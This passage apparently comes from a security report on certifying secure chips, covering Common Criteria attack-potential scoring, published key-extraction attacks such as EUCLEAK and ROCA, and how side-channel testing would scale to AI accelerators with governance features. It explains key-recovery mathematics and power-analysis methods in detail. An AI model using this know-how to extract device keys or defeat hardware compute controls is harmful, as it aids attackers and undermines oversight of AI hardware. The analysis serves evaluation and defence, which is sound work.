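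Adding points makes more sense if they measure how rare a capable attacker is. If one potential attacker in ten has the equipment, one in ten has the skill, and the two are independent, then one in a hundred has both. Adding the points would correspond to multiplying these fractions. But equipment and skill are not independent, since an organisation that owns a focused ion beam usually employs someone who can use it, so the sum counts much of the same obstacle twice. A score based on rarity is also a poor guide to what an attack would cost a government laboratory, which may already have the instruments, the experts and the time.

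The weights also differ between the smartcard method and the general Common Criteria method, which rates both phases together. According to O'Donoghue's comparison, time accounts for up to 19 of the 57 points in the general method, or one third. In the smartcard table, it accounts for up to 16 of 76, about one fifth, excluding the extra points for packages. Both sets of weights are conventions that experts agreed on.

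Even so, under any reasonable weights, an attack that needs at least as much as another on every factor will never score lower. The weights matter when one attack needs more of one resource but less of another, and they matter most when it is harder in one of the two phases but easier in the other.

For example, the lowest-scoring attack on one chip might take several experts more than a month to devise, with critical information, bespoke equipment and between 10 and 29 samples, which scores 24 points. Once they have written the script, a proficient attacker with standard equipment can repeat the attack in less than a day, which adds 7 points. The total is 31, so the chip passes AVA_VAN.5. On a second chip, one expert with public information and specialised equipment might find an attack within a month, for 11 points, but an expert would need more than a month to repeat it on each new sample,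 for another 16. This chip scores 27 and fails. Yet once someone has written the script, the first chip protects a thousand accelerators far less well, because an owner can break each one in less than a day instead of more than a month. Separate subtotals for devising and repeating the attack would show this, but they are in the confidential evaluation report.

### What critics say

Most published criticism of the scoring concerns the range of attacks it can be applied to. O'Donoghue says it barely accounts for attacks with several parts. His example is an exploit against Qualcomm's trusted execution environment that combined four vulnerabilities. He rates each one at six to eight points for identification, based on one expert, one sample, standard equipment and up to a week or a month of work. The current table would give each eight or nine.

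The laboratory rates the whole path once, so it doesn't add up separate scores for the four vulnerabilities. If finding all of them took the expert more than a month, identification would earn 11 points. Running the finished script would add two points if a layman could do it on a standard computer in less than an hour. The total of 13 would be too low for any rating, although O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks on these environments are rare and almost always need several vulnerabilities. The low score is defensible if anyone can run the script, but it reflects very little of the difficulty of developing the attack.

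Thiebeauld considered the rating an effective tool that let experts speak almost the same language. His main concern was that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue, with no obvious rule for managing the risk afterwards as attacks improve. ENISA expects to revise its equipment list as tools become cheaper and easier to get. If the price of a bespoke instrument fell below 200,000 euros, an attack that needed it in both phases would lose four points, and a chip with a score of 31 would drop to 27 even though the chip had not changed. Thiebeauld also pointed out that no active committee existed to maintain such ratings outside secure chips and payment terminals. Neither he nor O’Donoghue discusses whether points for different resources can properly be added.

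### How far two laboratories can differ

Several ratings depend on judgement. The laboratory rates expertise case by case when the level is unclear, and ENISA acknowledges that countries have not yet agreed on what counts as a standard method for removing a chip's package.

In Thiebeauld's example, laboratories can place the chip in different resistance categories even if they change no single rating by more than one level. If one laboratory thinks that a proficient attacker could devise the power analysis and that the necessary design information is sensitive, not critical, the total falls from 26 to 21 and the chip is placed in Enhanced-Basic. If another decides that identification takes more than a month and that an expert needs several days for exploitation, the total rises to 31 and the chip is placed in High.

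A ten-point gap is unlikely, because all the disagreements would have to shift the score in the same direction and the certification body reviews each calculation against shared examples. A difference of two or three points is more plausible, and near the threshold it would decide whether a chip is certified.

There seems to be no published experiment in which several laboratories independently scored the same attack. *Inter-CESTI* (ANSSI, Amossys, EDSI and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest, a French exercise from 2019. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, gave the same encrypted storage device to all ten laboratories licensed under a simpler national scheme. It deliberately assigned mostly hardware tests to software specialists and more software tests to hardware specialists. Several laboratories independently examined the device's start-up code, but some disturbed it with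 voltage or electromagnetic pulses while others used mathematical methods to look for errors. Because their test plans differed, the exercise doesn't show how closely the laboratories would have agreed on a score.

Laboratories may differ more in the attacks they find than in the points they award. If one laboratory finds a 26-point attack and another finds nothing below 35, they may reach opposite verdicts even if they apply the scoring table the same way. The chip's score is that of the lowest-scoring attack the evaluators found in the time they had, so the chip may be easier to break than its certificate implies.

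## Have chips with the highest rating stood up to attack?

Researchers have extracted secret keys from several certified security chips, usually with modest equipment. The best-known cases are EUCLEAK, ROCA, Minerva and an attack on Google's Titan security key. In all four, the weakness was in cryptographic code that the chip maker supplied with the chip, and the researchers did not have to alter a circuit.

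### Signatures that gave away the key

EUCLEAK, Minerva and the Titan attack all targeted ECDSA, a standard method for digital signatures that an accelerator could also use to sign reports. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and derives a public value r from it. It then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone with the message and its signature knows h, r and s. If they also learn k for a single signature, they can work out the private key, because d = (sk − h)/r mod n. A few bits of information about k from each of many signatures may be enough too. The chip therefore has to hide k as carefully as the key itself.

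Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK in September 2024. The time Infineon's library took to compute k⁻¹ varied with the numbers involved, and a small electromagnetic probe near the chip could pick up the variation. Roche needed about 11,000 euros' worth of equipment and a few minutes of measurement. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a token for logging in to websites, which contains Infineon's SLE78 chip. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirmed that older versions of its iShield Key 1 token had the same weakness.

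The security company NCC Group has since reproduced EUCLEAK, after receiving a request in late 2024 (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

Roche had attacked the Titan key with his colleague Victor Lomné in 2021. Its chip, NXP's A700X, leaked partial information about k through its electromagnetic emissions, and they recovered a private key from 6,000 signatures. They needed the token for several hours and had to open its casing. The equipment cost about 13,000 dollars, according to *Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements*, a blog post by the hardware wallet seller Tangem. The post dates the last Common Criteria evaluation of the related P5x chip family to 2015.

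The Minerva attack, which Jan Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in Brno disclosed in 2019, needed no probe. An Athena IDProtect smartcard with an Atmel chip signed slightly faster when k was shorter. The researchers timed the card's responses and recovered the key after 2,100 signatures. They found the same flaw in five software libraries.

### RSA keys from a small pool

ROCA came from the same university. RSA, an older method for encryption and signatures, relies on the difficulty of factoring a public number N into two secret primes. To generate primes quickly, an Infineon library built each one in the form

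p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and k and a are random (k here has nothing to do with the k in ECDSA). For a 2,048-bit key, this leaves roughly 2³⁰⁸ possible primes instead of about 2¹⁰¹³. Trying them all would still be hopeless, but the known structure lets an attacker use a mathematical shortcut devised by Don Coppersmith in the 1990s.

The attacker needs only the public key. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) gives a worst case of under three months on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key and 100 years for a 2,048-bit key, and the work can be divided among many machines. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), breaking the shorter key on rented machines would take 45 minutes and cost at most 76 dollars, while breaking the longer one would take 17 days and cost at most 40,300 dollars. The same structure appears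 in the public modulus N, so an ordinary laptop can recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds. Nemec estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a comment by the security company RSA, says that the chip and its firmware were certified at EAL5+, and Infineon's trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip for computers, at EAL4+. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7, and each is a package of Common Criteria requirements. The plus sign means that the maker has added stricter requirements, which for smartcard chips usually include AVA_VAN.5. *ROCA*, the disclosure page of the Brno research group CRoCS, traces the flaw in certified devices back to at least 2012.

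### What EUCLEAK would score today

Roche's account is detailed enough to rate the attack roughly with ENISA's current table. He worked alone and had no confidential documents. He learned how the library behaved from a Feitian smartcard, which uses a similar Infineon chip and lets anyone load their own programs. Under the rules for sibling products, this card might count as a public sample or, because its usefulness wasn't widely known, as a restricted one. Several other ratings are also debatable, so the table here gives a lenient and a strict estimate of the effort.

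| Factor | Identification, low | Identification, high | Exploitation, low | Exploitation, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Over four months: 6 | Under one day: 3 | Under one week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
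| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Subtotal | 11 | 16 | 7 | 12 |

The total is between 18 and 28 points, and AVA_VAN.5 requires 31, so a chip with this leak would fail even on the high estimate. Rating the identification as work for multiple experts would add only two points.

ROCA would score lower. If an expert needed more than a month to devise the attack and rented computers count as standard equipment, breaking a 1,024-bit key scores about 13 points, too few for the chip to earn any rating. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes longer, which raises the score to about 19.

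A laboratory could have found the EUCLEAK leak and still passed the chip. If its evaluators had noticed the problem in confidential source code, they might have assumed that an attacker would need the same code. They would then have counted six points for critical design information instead of two for the Feitian card, raising the high estimate from 28 to 32, which is enough to pass. That would have been a mistake, because an attacker could learn the same thing from the Feitian card, which was sold at retail. Outsiders can't tell whether any laboratory reasoned this way or whether all of them missed the leak.

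### Why evaluators missed the flaws

Certifiers usually point out that attacks improve after a chip has passed. In its report on one of the many Infineon chips it has certified, Germany's federal cybersecurity office therefore advises regular reassessment, for example every year if other products build on the result (BSI, 2024).

This explanation fits the Titan attack reasonably well. Evaluators had long tested for electromagnetic leaks. In 2012, Boswell listed these leaks among the attacks that had already changed what evaluators expected of a chip. But Lomné and Roche used machine learning to sort faint signals without knowing any of the secrets in advance, more than five years after the evaluation, which Tangem dates to 2015.

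ROCA is harder to judge. Nobody had published the attack before 2017, although Coppersmith's method, which it uses, was about twenty years old. In 2016 the Brno group compared millions of keys from different cards and libraries and noticed that Infineon's had an unusual distribution. A laboratory could have run a similar statistical test at little cost, and it also had access to the design.

The type of attack used in EUCLEAK was already known, but apparently nobody had tried it successfully on that part of Infineon's code. In 2017, Cesar Pereida García and Billy Bob Brumley had recovered ECDSA keys from the same operation, the inversion of k, in the widely used software library OpenSSL. Evaluations of Infineon's library continued for another seven years. The evaluators should have had an advantage over Roche, because developers of high-security products commonly give them design details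 and prepared samples (Herbst, 2024, *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices*).

The eighty evaluations that missed the flaw were probably far from independent. If they had been independent, and each had even a one-in-twenty chance of finding it, the probability that all eighty would miss it would have been under 2 per cent. The BSI report covers the sixth version of a certificate and records that the laboratory reused results from the fifth. The same laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, also evaluated the SLE78 version that BSI certified in July 2024. Reusing results saves money when little has changed, but it can carry an oversight from one certificate to the next.

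Some flaws are in a part or property of the product that the certificate doesn't cover. Minerva's card was certified under FIPS 140-2, a North American standard for cryptographic products that didn't require laboratories to test for timing leaks unless the maker claimed protection against them. The German scheme can leave a function partly unrated even when it is inside the target of evaluation (TOE). According to BSI's report, the vulnerability assessment doesn't rate algorithms suitable for encryption and decryption, because of a provision in German law. RSA works for both encryption and signatures, so a similar exclusion may have applied to some of the functions behind ROCA.

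More recently, in July 2025, the Polish company Security Explorations reported that it had extracted a private key from an embedded SIM made by Kigen. It exploited a weakness in Java Card, the software that runs small applications on the SIM. It did not need to break the security chip's hardware, so certifying the chip would not have prevented the attack.

### What makers and certifiers did next

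BSI acted on EUCLEAK before it became public. On 8 July 2024, BSI issued a new certificate for a chip in the SLE78 family and removed all the cryptographic libraries and their security claims from the certificate's scope (BSI, 2024). The hardware kept its EAL6+ rating, which includes AVA_VAN.5. A customer who checked only that the chip had a current certificate could easily miss that the certificate no longer covered the vulnerable code.

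Infineon corrected the library, and BSI later certified three Infineon TPMs with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI told heise that it was still examining other products and that manufacturers would inform their customers, since the certified chips are part of long supply chains. Some devices could be updated, but the owners of others would have to manage the risk.

German identity documents were not affected. They may contain Infineon chips, but they don't use Infineon's cryptographic library with them, according to BSI in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Yubico replaced the library in firmware version 5.7, but owners can't update the firmware on existing YubiKeys. Early reports to heise online suggested that Yubico was refusing to exchange individual customers' keys because it considered the risk low.

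Even when a certificate covers corrected software, customers may need to check which version their device contains. BSI (2024) recertified another Infineon chip, the M7892 B11, with a choice of three versions of the elliptic-curve library, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate number alone which one is installed.

ROCA caused much more disruption. The Brno group told Infineon in February 2017 and waited eight months before publishing. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates. Estonia had issued about 750,000 vulnerable identity cards, which citizens used for legal signatures and online voting. On 3 November, the government blocked the affected cards and began replacing their certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials had found no evidence of identity theft by then.

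After the Titan attack, NXP confirmed that the flaw affected its elliptic-curve library up to version 2.9 on two older chip families. Several software projects affected by Minerva changed their code.

These repairs depended on owners who wanted their devices to be safe. The owner of an accelerator with a governance feature might prefer to keep the vulnerable version, so the issuer would need a way to force the update or to reject signatures from chips without it. EUCLEAK would also be easier for such an owner than for a thief, who has to open someone else's YubiKey and return it before its owner notices. Swissbit rated the flaw in its token at only 4.9 out of 10 for severity, partly because an attacker needs to possess the token.

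Attacks like these are supposed to make later evaluations stricter. BSI requires certificate owners to report newly discovered vulnerabilities immediately, and the expert group can add a mature attack to its catalogue. Boswell noted that a useful catalogue entry would state clearly when an attack applies and how to prevent it, but that most attacks aren't presented that way. In response to EUCLEAK, the group could add anything from a test for one method of inverting a number to a check of every operation that handles k, but outside researchers can't check how it responded.

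### Certified chips and ordinary microcontrollers

Ordinary microcontrollers have often failed against simpler equipment. In 2020, Kraken Security Labs, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, extracted the secret from Trezor hardware wallets with about 15 minutes of physical access. The wallets stored the secret in a general-purpose microcontroller, which the team disturbed through its power supply. Kraken estimated that the attack device would cost about $75 if mass-produced. In 2019, a researcher known as LimitedResults used a similar method to read the encryption and secure-boot keys of the ESP32, a popular microcontroller without a smartcard-grade certificate.

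EUCLEAK required more expensive equipment and a better understanding of cryptography than these attacks on microcontrollers. It exposed an individual signing key, while they gave access to protected memory. Attackers also have good reason to bypass a secure element if the device around it is weaker. Trezor later added a certified secure element to its wallets, but in 2025 the security team of its competitor Ledger showed that attackers could still tamper with the ordinary microcontroller next to it in the Trezor Safe 3.

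The comparison favours certified chips, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to certification. Secure elements have dedicated sensors and encrypted memories, which a good manufacturer might include without an outside evaluation. The advantage of certified chips is also mostly against physical attacks. Minerva needed only a computer and a card reader, and ROCA didn't require access to the chip at all. Giving independent teams the same budget to attack certified and uncertified chips with similar protections could better isolate the effect of certification, but there seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

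*sec-certs* (2024), by Adam Janovsky and colleagues, used automated tools to match Common Criteria certificates in bulk with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. It found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The requirements may not be the cause, since products with strict requirements may be smaller, and fewer people may have the equipment to look for their flaws. *Chain of Trust* (2024), by the same group, traced references among 5,394 certificates. It found about a dozen certified components that at least a tenth of all certified products relied on, so a missed flaw in one of these components can undermine hundreds of certificates.

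### The attacks nobody publishes

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because most failed attacks are never made public. Researchers seldom publish them, and journal editors have little interest in a report that a chip resisted for six months. Evaluation laboratories see many failed attacks but keep them confidential. The laboratories also find weaknesses that makers repair before certification. These repairs are probably much of the good that evaluation does, and most of them also go unreported.

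It also leaves out some failures. Criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to announce that they can break a chip, and a laboratory that finds a flaw in a product already on sale may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. Few independent researchers have the skills and equipment to look. Roche took part in both the Titan attack and EUCLEAK, which together broke the elliptic-curve code of two of the largest makers of secure elements. One small company did this with equipment costing little more than 10,000 euros each time, so other certified libraries may contain similar flaws that no outsider has looked for.

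Certification bodies could fill part of this gap without revealing how any attack works. They could publish how many chips failed their first evaluation, how many weaknesses the laboratories found, and how often a later evaluation found a weakness that an earlier one had missed.

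## Do side-channel tests work on a chip that draws a kilowatt?

EUCLEAK needed only a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements, but the chip it broke was small and drew little power. In an accelerator, the root of trust may share a die with compute engines that draw hundreds of watts, and the engines' emissions could hide its faint signal. A laboratory can estimate how much protection this gives, because the number of measurements an attacker needs depends predictably on the signal's strength.

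### How correlation reveals a key

The usual method is correlation power analysis, which Brier and colleagues introduced in 2004. The attacker has the chip encrypt many known inputs and, for each one, records a trace, which is a graph of the chip's power use over time. Traces of its electromagnetic emission also work.

A 128-bit AES key has too many possible values for an attacker to try them all. But AES begins by combining each input byte with one key byte, so the attacker can guess the 16 key bytes separately. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are only 4,096 guesses in total.

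For each guess, the attacker calculates what the chip would have computed from each known input if the guess were right. Overwriting a value in a register takes slightly more energy when more bits change, so the attacker can predict which encryptions should have used more power. The attacker then compares the predictions with the traces, typically using Pearson's correlation coefficient r, as *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) explains. The coefficient is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Predictions from a wrong guess have little to do with what the chip did, so the guess with the highest correlation is probably right.

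An accelerator would sign its reports with a private key. In ECDSA, the secret number k changes with every signature, so an attacker can't accumulate evidence about it across signatures. But the private key stays the same, and the chip multiplies it by a public number that changes each time. The attacker can target that multiplication with a correlation attack, which requires a fixed secret combined with a known, changing input.

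### How many measurements it takes

Even a tiny correlation gives the key away if the attacker collects enough traces. A common rule of thumb for the number of traces is

n ≈ 28/r²

The rule follows from how much a measured correlation varies by chance. Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), turns the coefficient into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution and a variance of 1/(n − 3). For small correlations, the transformed value is almost the same as r. The correct guess has an expected value of r and a wrong guess has an expected value of zero, so the difference between them has a variance of about 2/(n − 3). For the correct guess to beat a particular wrong one with a probability of 99.99 per cent, r must be 3.72 standard deviations:

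r = 3.72 × √(2/(n − 3)), so n = 3 + 2 × 3.72²/r² ≈ 28/r²

An attacker must rule out 255 wrong guesses for each key byte. Recovering all 16 bytes with 99 per cent probability takes about 42/r² traces, 50 per cent more than ruling out a single wrong guess.

The next table applies the simpler rule to a chip that performs 1,000 operations a second. It uses ENISA's points for elapsed time and counts only the time spent taking measurements.

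| Correlation | Traces | Time needed | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 3 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 280,000 | 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 28 million | 8 hours | 1 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 billion | 32 days | 5 | 8 |
| 0.00001 | 280 billion | 9 years | Probably not practical | Probably not practical |

If the correlation falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the attack takes ten thousand times as long but scores only four more points. A developer who relies on noise to pass AVA_VAN.5 therefore needs a lot of it.

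When noise dominates the measurement, the number of traces an attack needs grows in proportion to the noise power. *Power-Based Side-Channel Attack for AES Key Extraction on the ATMega328 Microcontroller* (2022) recovered keys from a small chip using averaged traces from 300 to 600 inputs. If unrelated circuits added enough activity to raise the noise power ten thousandfold, the same attack would need three to six million. At 1,000 a second, an attacker could collect them in under two hours.

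That speed is optimistic for many setups. The microcontroller experiment took half an hour for every 100 inputs, and at that pace 28 million would take 16 years. The fastest GPU experiments with reported collection times collected a few dozen traces a second. At 23 a second, 28 million traces would take two weeks, which scores nine points instead of four.

Computing the correlations is less of an obstacle, because GPUs can speed it up and an owner of AI accelerators is unlikely to run short of them. *Accelerating Correlation Power Analysis Using Graphics Processing Units (GPUs)* (Gamaarachchi and Ragel, 2014) reports that a GPU ran the analysis 1,300 times as fast as a single processor thread.

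### What researchers have measured

No one seems to have published an experiment that extracted a device key from the root of trust of a current data-centre accelerator. In the closest experiments, researchers targeted encryption programs on GPUs, model weights on small AI chips, and keys in mobile processors.

In 2015 Luo and colleagues recovered an AES key from an Nvidia Tesla, a data-centre GPU. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that parallel threads and units performing separate encryptions at the same time added noise to their measurements. They removed other sources of noise, including the cooling fan, and collected more traces. *Electro-magnetic Analysis of GPU-based AES Implementation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes what it calls the first electromagnetic attack of this kind. In both cases AES ran as an ordinary program on the compute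 engines, so the results show that those engines leak. They don't show whether a root of trust leaks, because it has its own, much smaller circuit.

More recent work has focused on AI models. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with built-in GPUs for products such as cameras and robots. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic on Nvidia's AI chips. It also tested whether weights could be detected from a distance on an RTX 4090, a gaming card rated at 450 watts. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) identified which of 50 sensitive words a language model on a Raspberry Pi 5 was producing.

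Evidence about keys in larger chips comes mainly from *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey that includes several attacks on cryptographic co-processors.

| Target | What the attackers recovered | Measurements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeagleBone Black computer, AES in software | 128-bit key | 20,000 traces | *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* |
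| Same computer, AES co-processor | 256-bit key | 500 million traces | *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* |
| Co-processor in a mobile chip | Firmware decryption key | 12.5 million operations | *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* |
| Jetson Nano | 9,564 model parameters | Up to 20 million traces in 10 days | *BarraCUDA* |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 316 model parameters | Up to 3 million traces in 1 day | *BarraCUDA* |
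| Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | 288 model weights | Average given as both 100,000 and 300,000 traces | *Kraken* |
| RTX 4090, from 25 and 100 cm | Shortlists for single weights | 1 to 2 million traces | *Kraken* |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Words in a model's output, with 97.2% accuracy | 120,750 traces, mostly for training | Alhalawani and colleagues |

For the close-range attacks on the Jetson boards and the Raspberry Pi, the researchers used a small magnetic-field probe and a high-end oscilloscope, much like the equipment on a smartcard bench. For the RTX 4090, they used an antenna and a software-defined radio.

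The attacks are becoming more efficient. *Kraken* attacked an Orin Nano whose GPU ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz and whose Tensor Cores did more work in parallel, yet it generally needed no more traces than before. The improvement came from a better model of power use, which added up the activity of all 32 threads working together instead of following one. By combining three calculations involving the same weight, *Kraken* recovered that weight after about 10,000 traces. A laboratory that relied on *BarraCUDA*'s trace counts would have underestimated later attacks within three years.

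The long-range result is much weaker. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidates. In three tests from a metre away, through glass, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They concluded that exploiting the leak was not yet practical, but the experiment shows that a chip drawing hundreds of watts can leak information about its data without anyone opening the computer.

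Other attacks recover even less detail. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) identified the layer settings of models on Google's Edge TPU, which draws about two watts. It did so with 99.91 per cent accuracy but did not recover the weights. Knowing a model's layer settings doesn't help anyone forge a location report.

### Stealing a model and stealing a key

These experiments are a better guide to stealing AI models than to defeating governance features. A model has millions or billions of weights, while a device key is usually 128 or 256 bits. Partly because of this difference, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) describes recovering all the fine-grained information in a model as practically challenging. In *BarraCUDA*, the analysis took five or six minutes per weight once the traces were ready. At that rate, a million weights would take about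 ten years on one graphics card, although an attacker could divide the work among many cards.

A device key is much shorter than a model's weights but harder to observe. The compute engines use the weights constantly and consume most of the chip's power, whereas the root of trust is small and may use its key only at start-up or when it signs a report. An accelerator could therefore leak either one while protecting the other. The owner may not be interested in stealing weights, since someone who trains a model without a licence already has them.

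The co-processor results are more relevant. On the BeagleBone Black, the attack on the dedicated AES circuit took 25,000 times as many traces as the attack on AES in software, although the keys also differed in length. Such a circuit performs many steps at once, so each byte of the key contributes only a small part of the signal. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026) likewise found correlation analysis "rather inefficient" against a hardware version of AES. But an attacker who could record 1,000 traces a second would collect 500 million in less than six days. Recovering the key that decrypted firmware took far fewer operations, and accelerator makers may use keys for the same purpose.

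### Can a large chip hide its keys in noise?

Noise is a strong defence if the attacker measures the accelerator's main power supply while the chip is working. Suppose the root of trust's power use varies by one milliwatt depending on the key. The whole package draws 1,400 watts at full load, so the variation is less than one part in a million. Large networks of wiring and capacitors inside the package also smooth out rapid changes before they reach the circuit board, and any voltage regulators inside the package isolate the board from the die even further.

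*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) argues that GPUs tend to emit more observable signals than ordinary processors because they use more power. That may be true of the compute engines, but the extra power they draw doesn't make the root of trust's signals easier to measure.

However, the attacker can take measurements while the compute engines are idle. Secure boot happens before they start work, and an owner can leave them idle afterwards while asking the chip for signatures. Smartcard evaluators can seldom quiet the rest of the chip so easily. A designer could have the chip run meaningless calculations whenever it uses a key, which would use some extra energy, but the attacker could still average out the noise over more traces.

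A local probe also avoids much of the noise, because magnetic fields weaken with distance. *Kraken* mapped the die with infrared light, which passes through silicon, to decide where to place the probe. The choice of probe matters too. In *BarraCUDA*, one probe detected no GPU activity above the Orin Nano's chip but picked up a usable signal from nearby capacitors, while a probe for higher frequencies worked over the chip itself. Attackers can also separate signals by frequency. Kurian and colleagues kept only a narrow band around the Edge TPU's 500 MHz clock frequency.

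*BarraCUDA* also shows why workload size is a poor measure of noise. When the researchers increased the number of threads fourteenfold, the number of traces required rose only from 300,000 to 500,000. The GPU couldn't run all the extra threads at once, so most of them made the job longer rather than noisier. A much larger GPU would run more of them simultaneously. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues expected an attack on a data-centre GPU to cost more and perhaps need several probes, but they didn't test one.

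Fast clocks make measurement more expensive. *BarraCUDA* needed an oscilloscope that took at least five billion samples a second, even though neither GPU ran faster than 1 GHz. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed their processor's clock at 1,500 MHz to get more samples of the calculation they wanted. An accelerator's owner may also be able to lower its clock. The root of trust may run more slowly than the compute engines, in which case smartcard equipment might be fast enough.

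Cooling is the hardest part to judge. The Jetson teams removed the heatsinks, and the *BarraCUDA* team kept its boards cool with an external fan. Removing the heatsink exposed the silicon on the Orin Nano, whose processor has no metal lid. An accelerator at full load would overheat almost immediately without its cold plate. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues warned that removing the heatsink from even an RTX 4090 could damage the card or make it shut down. But if the attacker only needs to start the chip and record the root of trust, the compute engines may produce little heat. Nobody seems to have published a test of how long a large accelerator can run in this state with a probe against the die.

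### Limiting how often the chip uses a key

An attacker can choose a quiet moment to measure, but only from the times when the chip is using the key. If the root of trust used its key once at each start-up, and starting took a minute, collecting 28 million traces would take 53 years. With a correlation of 0.1, the attacker would need only 2,800 traces, which would take about two days to collect.

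Firmware decryption gives the attacker many more operations to measure at each start. A one-megabyte firmware file contains 65,536 AES blocks, so 28 million block operations take only 427 starts, or about seven hours. Most of these starts repeat the same data, but averaging the repeats reduces noise, which helps the attacker about as much as new data would.

Location checks could be just as exposed. If the chip signs every challenge it receives, its owner can send challenges all day and record the results. The maker could have the chip accept challenges only from approved servers, or limit it to an average of one signature a minute. The limit would have to persist when the chip loses power, which again raises the problem of storing a counter. Even with that limit, an attack like the one on the Titan key, which needed 6,000 signatures, would take only about four days.

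Profiling, which means training a statistical model on a sample with a known key, can reduce the number of measurements further. Alhalawani and colleagues trained their model on about 84,500 labelled traces, and it could then usually recognise a word from a new trace. The training and test traces came from the same collection, so this result doesn't show how well the method transfers to another device.

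### What laboratories could keep and what they would have to change

Correlation analysis and the formula for the number of traces work the same way on any chip. So does the standard leakage test, which compares two groups of traces, for example one recorded with fixed data and one with random data. Laboratories usually suspect a leak if the t-statistic for the difference between the groups is above 4.5 or below -4.5. Samples with known keys would be as useful for accelerators as they are for smartcards.

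The leakage test is sensitive, but it can't be the only pass criterion. *R-STELLAR* (2024) describes a protected AES circuit that showed detectable leakage after 2.5 million electromagnetic traces and 5 million power traces, but correlation analysis revealed no byte of the key even after 200 million electromagnetic traces. An unprotected version revealed its key after 2,300 power traces or 4,400 electromagnetic traces. The protected circuit would fail at a laboratory that required a clean leakage test, but might pass at one that required resistance to correlation analysis.

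Neither result is strong evidence against an attack that uses far more traces. In a sample of n traces, correlations smaller than about 4.5/√n are hard to distinguish from chance. A correlation just below that limit would reveal the key after about 1.4n traces. A laboratory that finds nothing in 200 million traces has therefore ruled out few attacks that need more than that. At 1,000 traces a second, an owner could collect 200 million in under three days.

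A pass mark for accelerators should therefore depend on how many times the chip can use its key during its service life. A limit of one use a minute allows about 2.6 million uses in five years. Evaluators could remove the limit on an open sample and record that many traces in an hour at 1,000 a second, or in 32 hours at the slower rate in *BarraCUDA*. If they failed to recover the key by a comfortable margin, even with profiling, an owner who measured continuously for five years would probably fail too. Without a limit, five years at 1,000 a second would yield about 158 billion traces, far more than a laboratory could collect in three months.

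The laboratory would have to test the chip with its compute engines both idle and busy, and rate it on the easier attack. It should also check any power and temperature sensors that software can read. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have carried out power attacks remotely through a software interface for power monitoring. *Energon* (2025) used power and thermal side channels to infer the architecture of AI models on GPUs. Sensor readings may be too slow or coarse to reveal a key, but an owner can collect them without removing the cold plate.

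The main new equipment would be a test stand that powers and cools the package while leaving room for a probe. Evaluators would also need to search a much larger surface. Two dies of 800 square millimetres each have about 1,600 measuring positions at one-millimetre spacing, compared with the 100 that Kurian and colleagues scanned on the Edge TPU. At 10,000 traces per position and 1,000 traces a second, the scan would take under five hours. Design documents could shorten it by showing where the root of trust is. If the stand cost more than 200,000 euros and the attack couldn't work without it, the equipment would count as bespoke and add four points over an ordinary side-channel bench. Those points would not apply to an attack that works on an idle chip cooled by a cheap fan.

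## Can fault injection be tested across a very large chip?

An evaluator looking for electromagnetic leaks needs about 1,600 measurement positions to cover two large dies. Fault injection can need many more attempts, because a disturbance is useful only if its location, timing and strength are all right.

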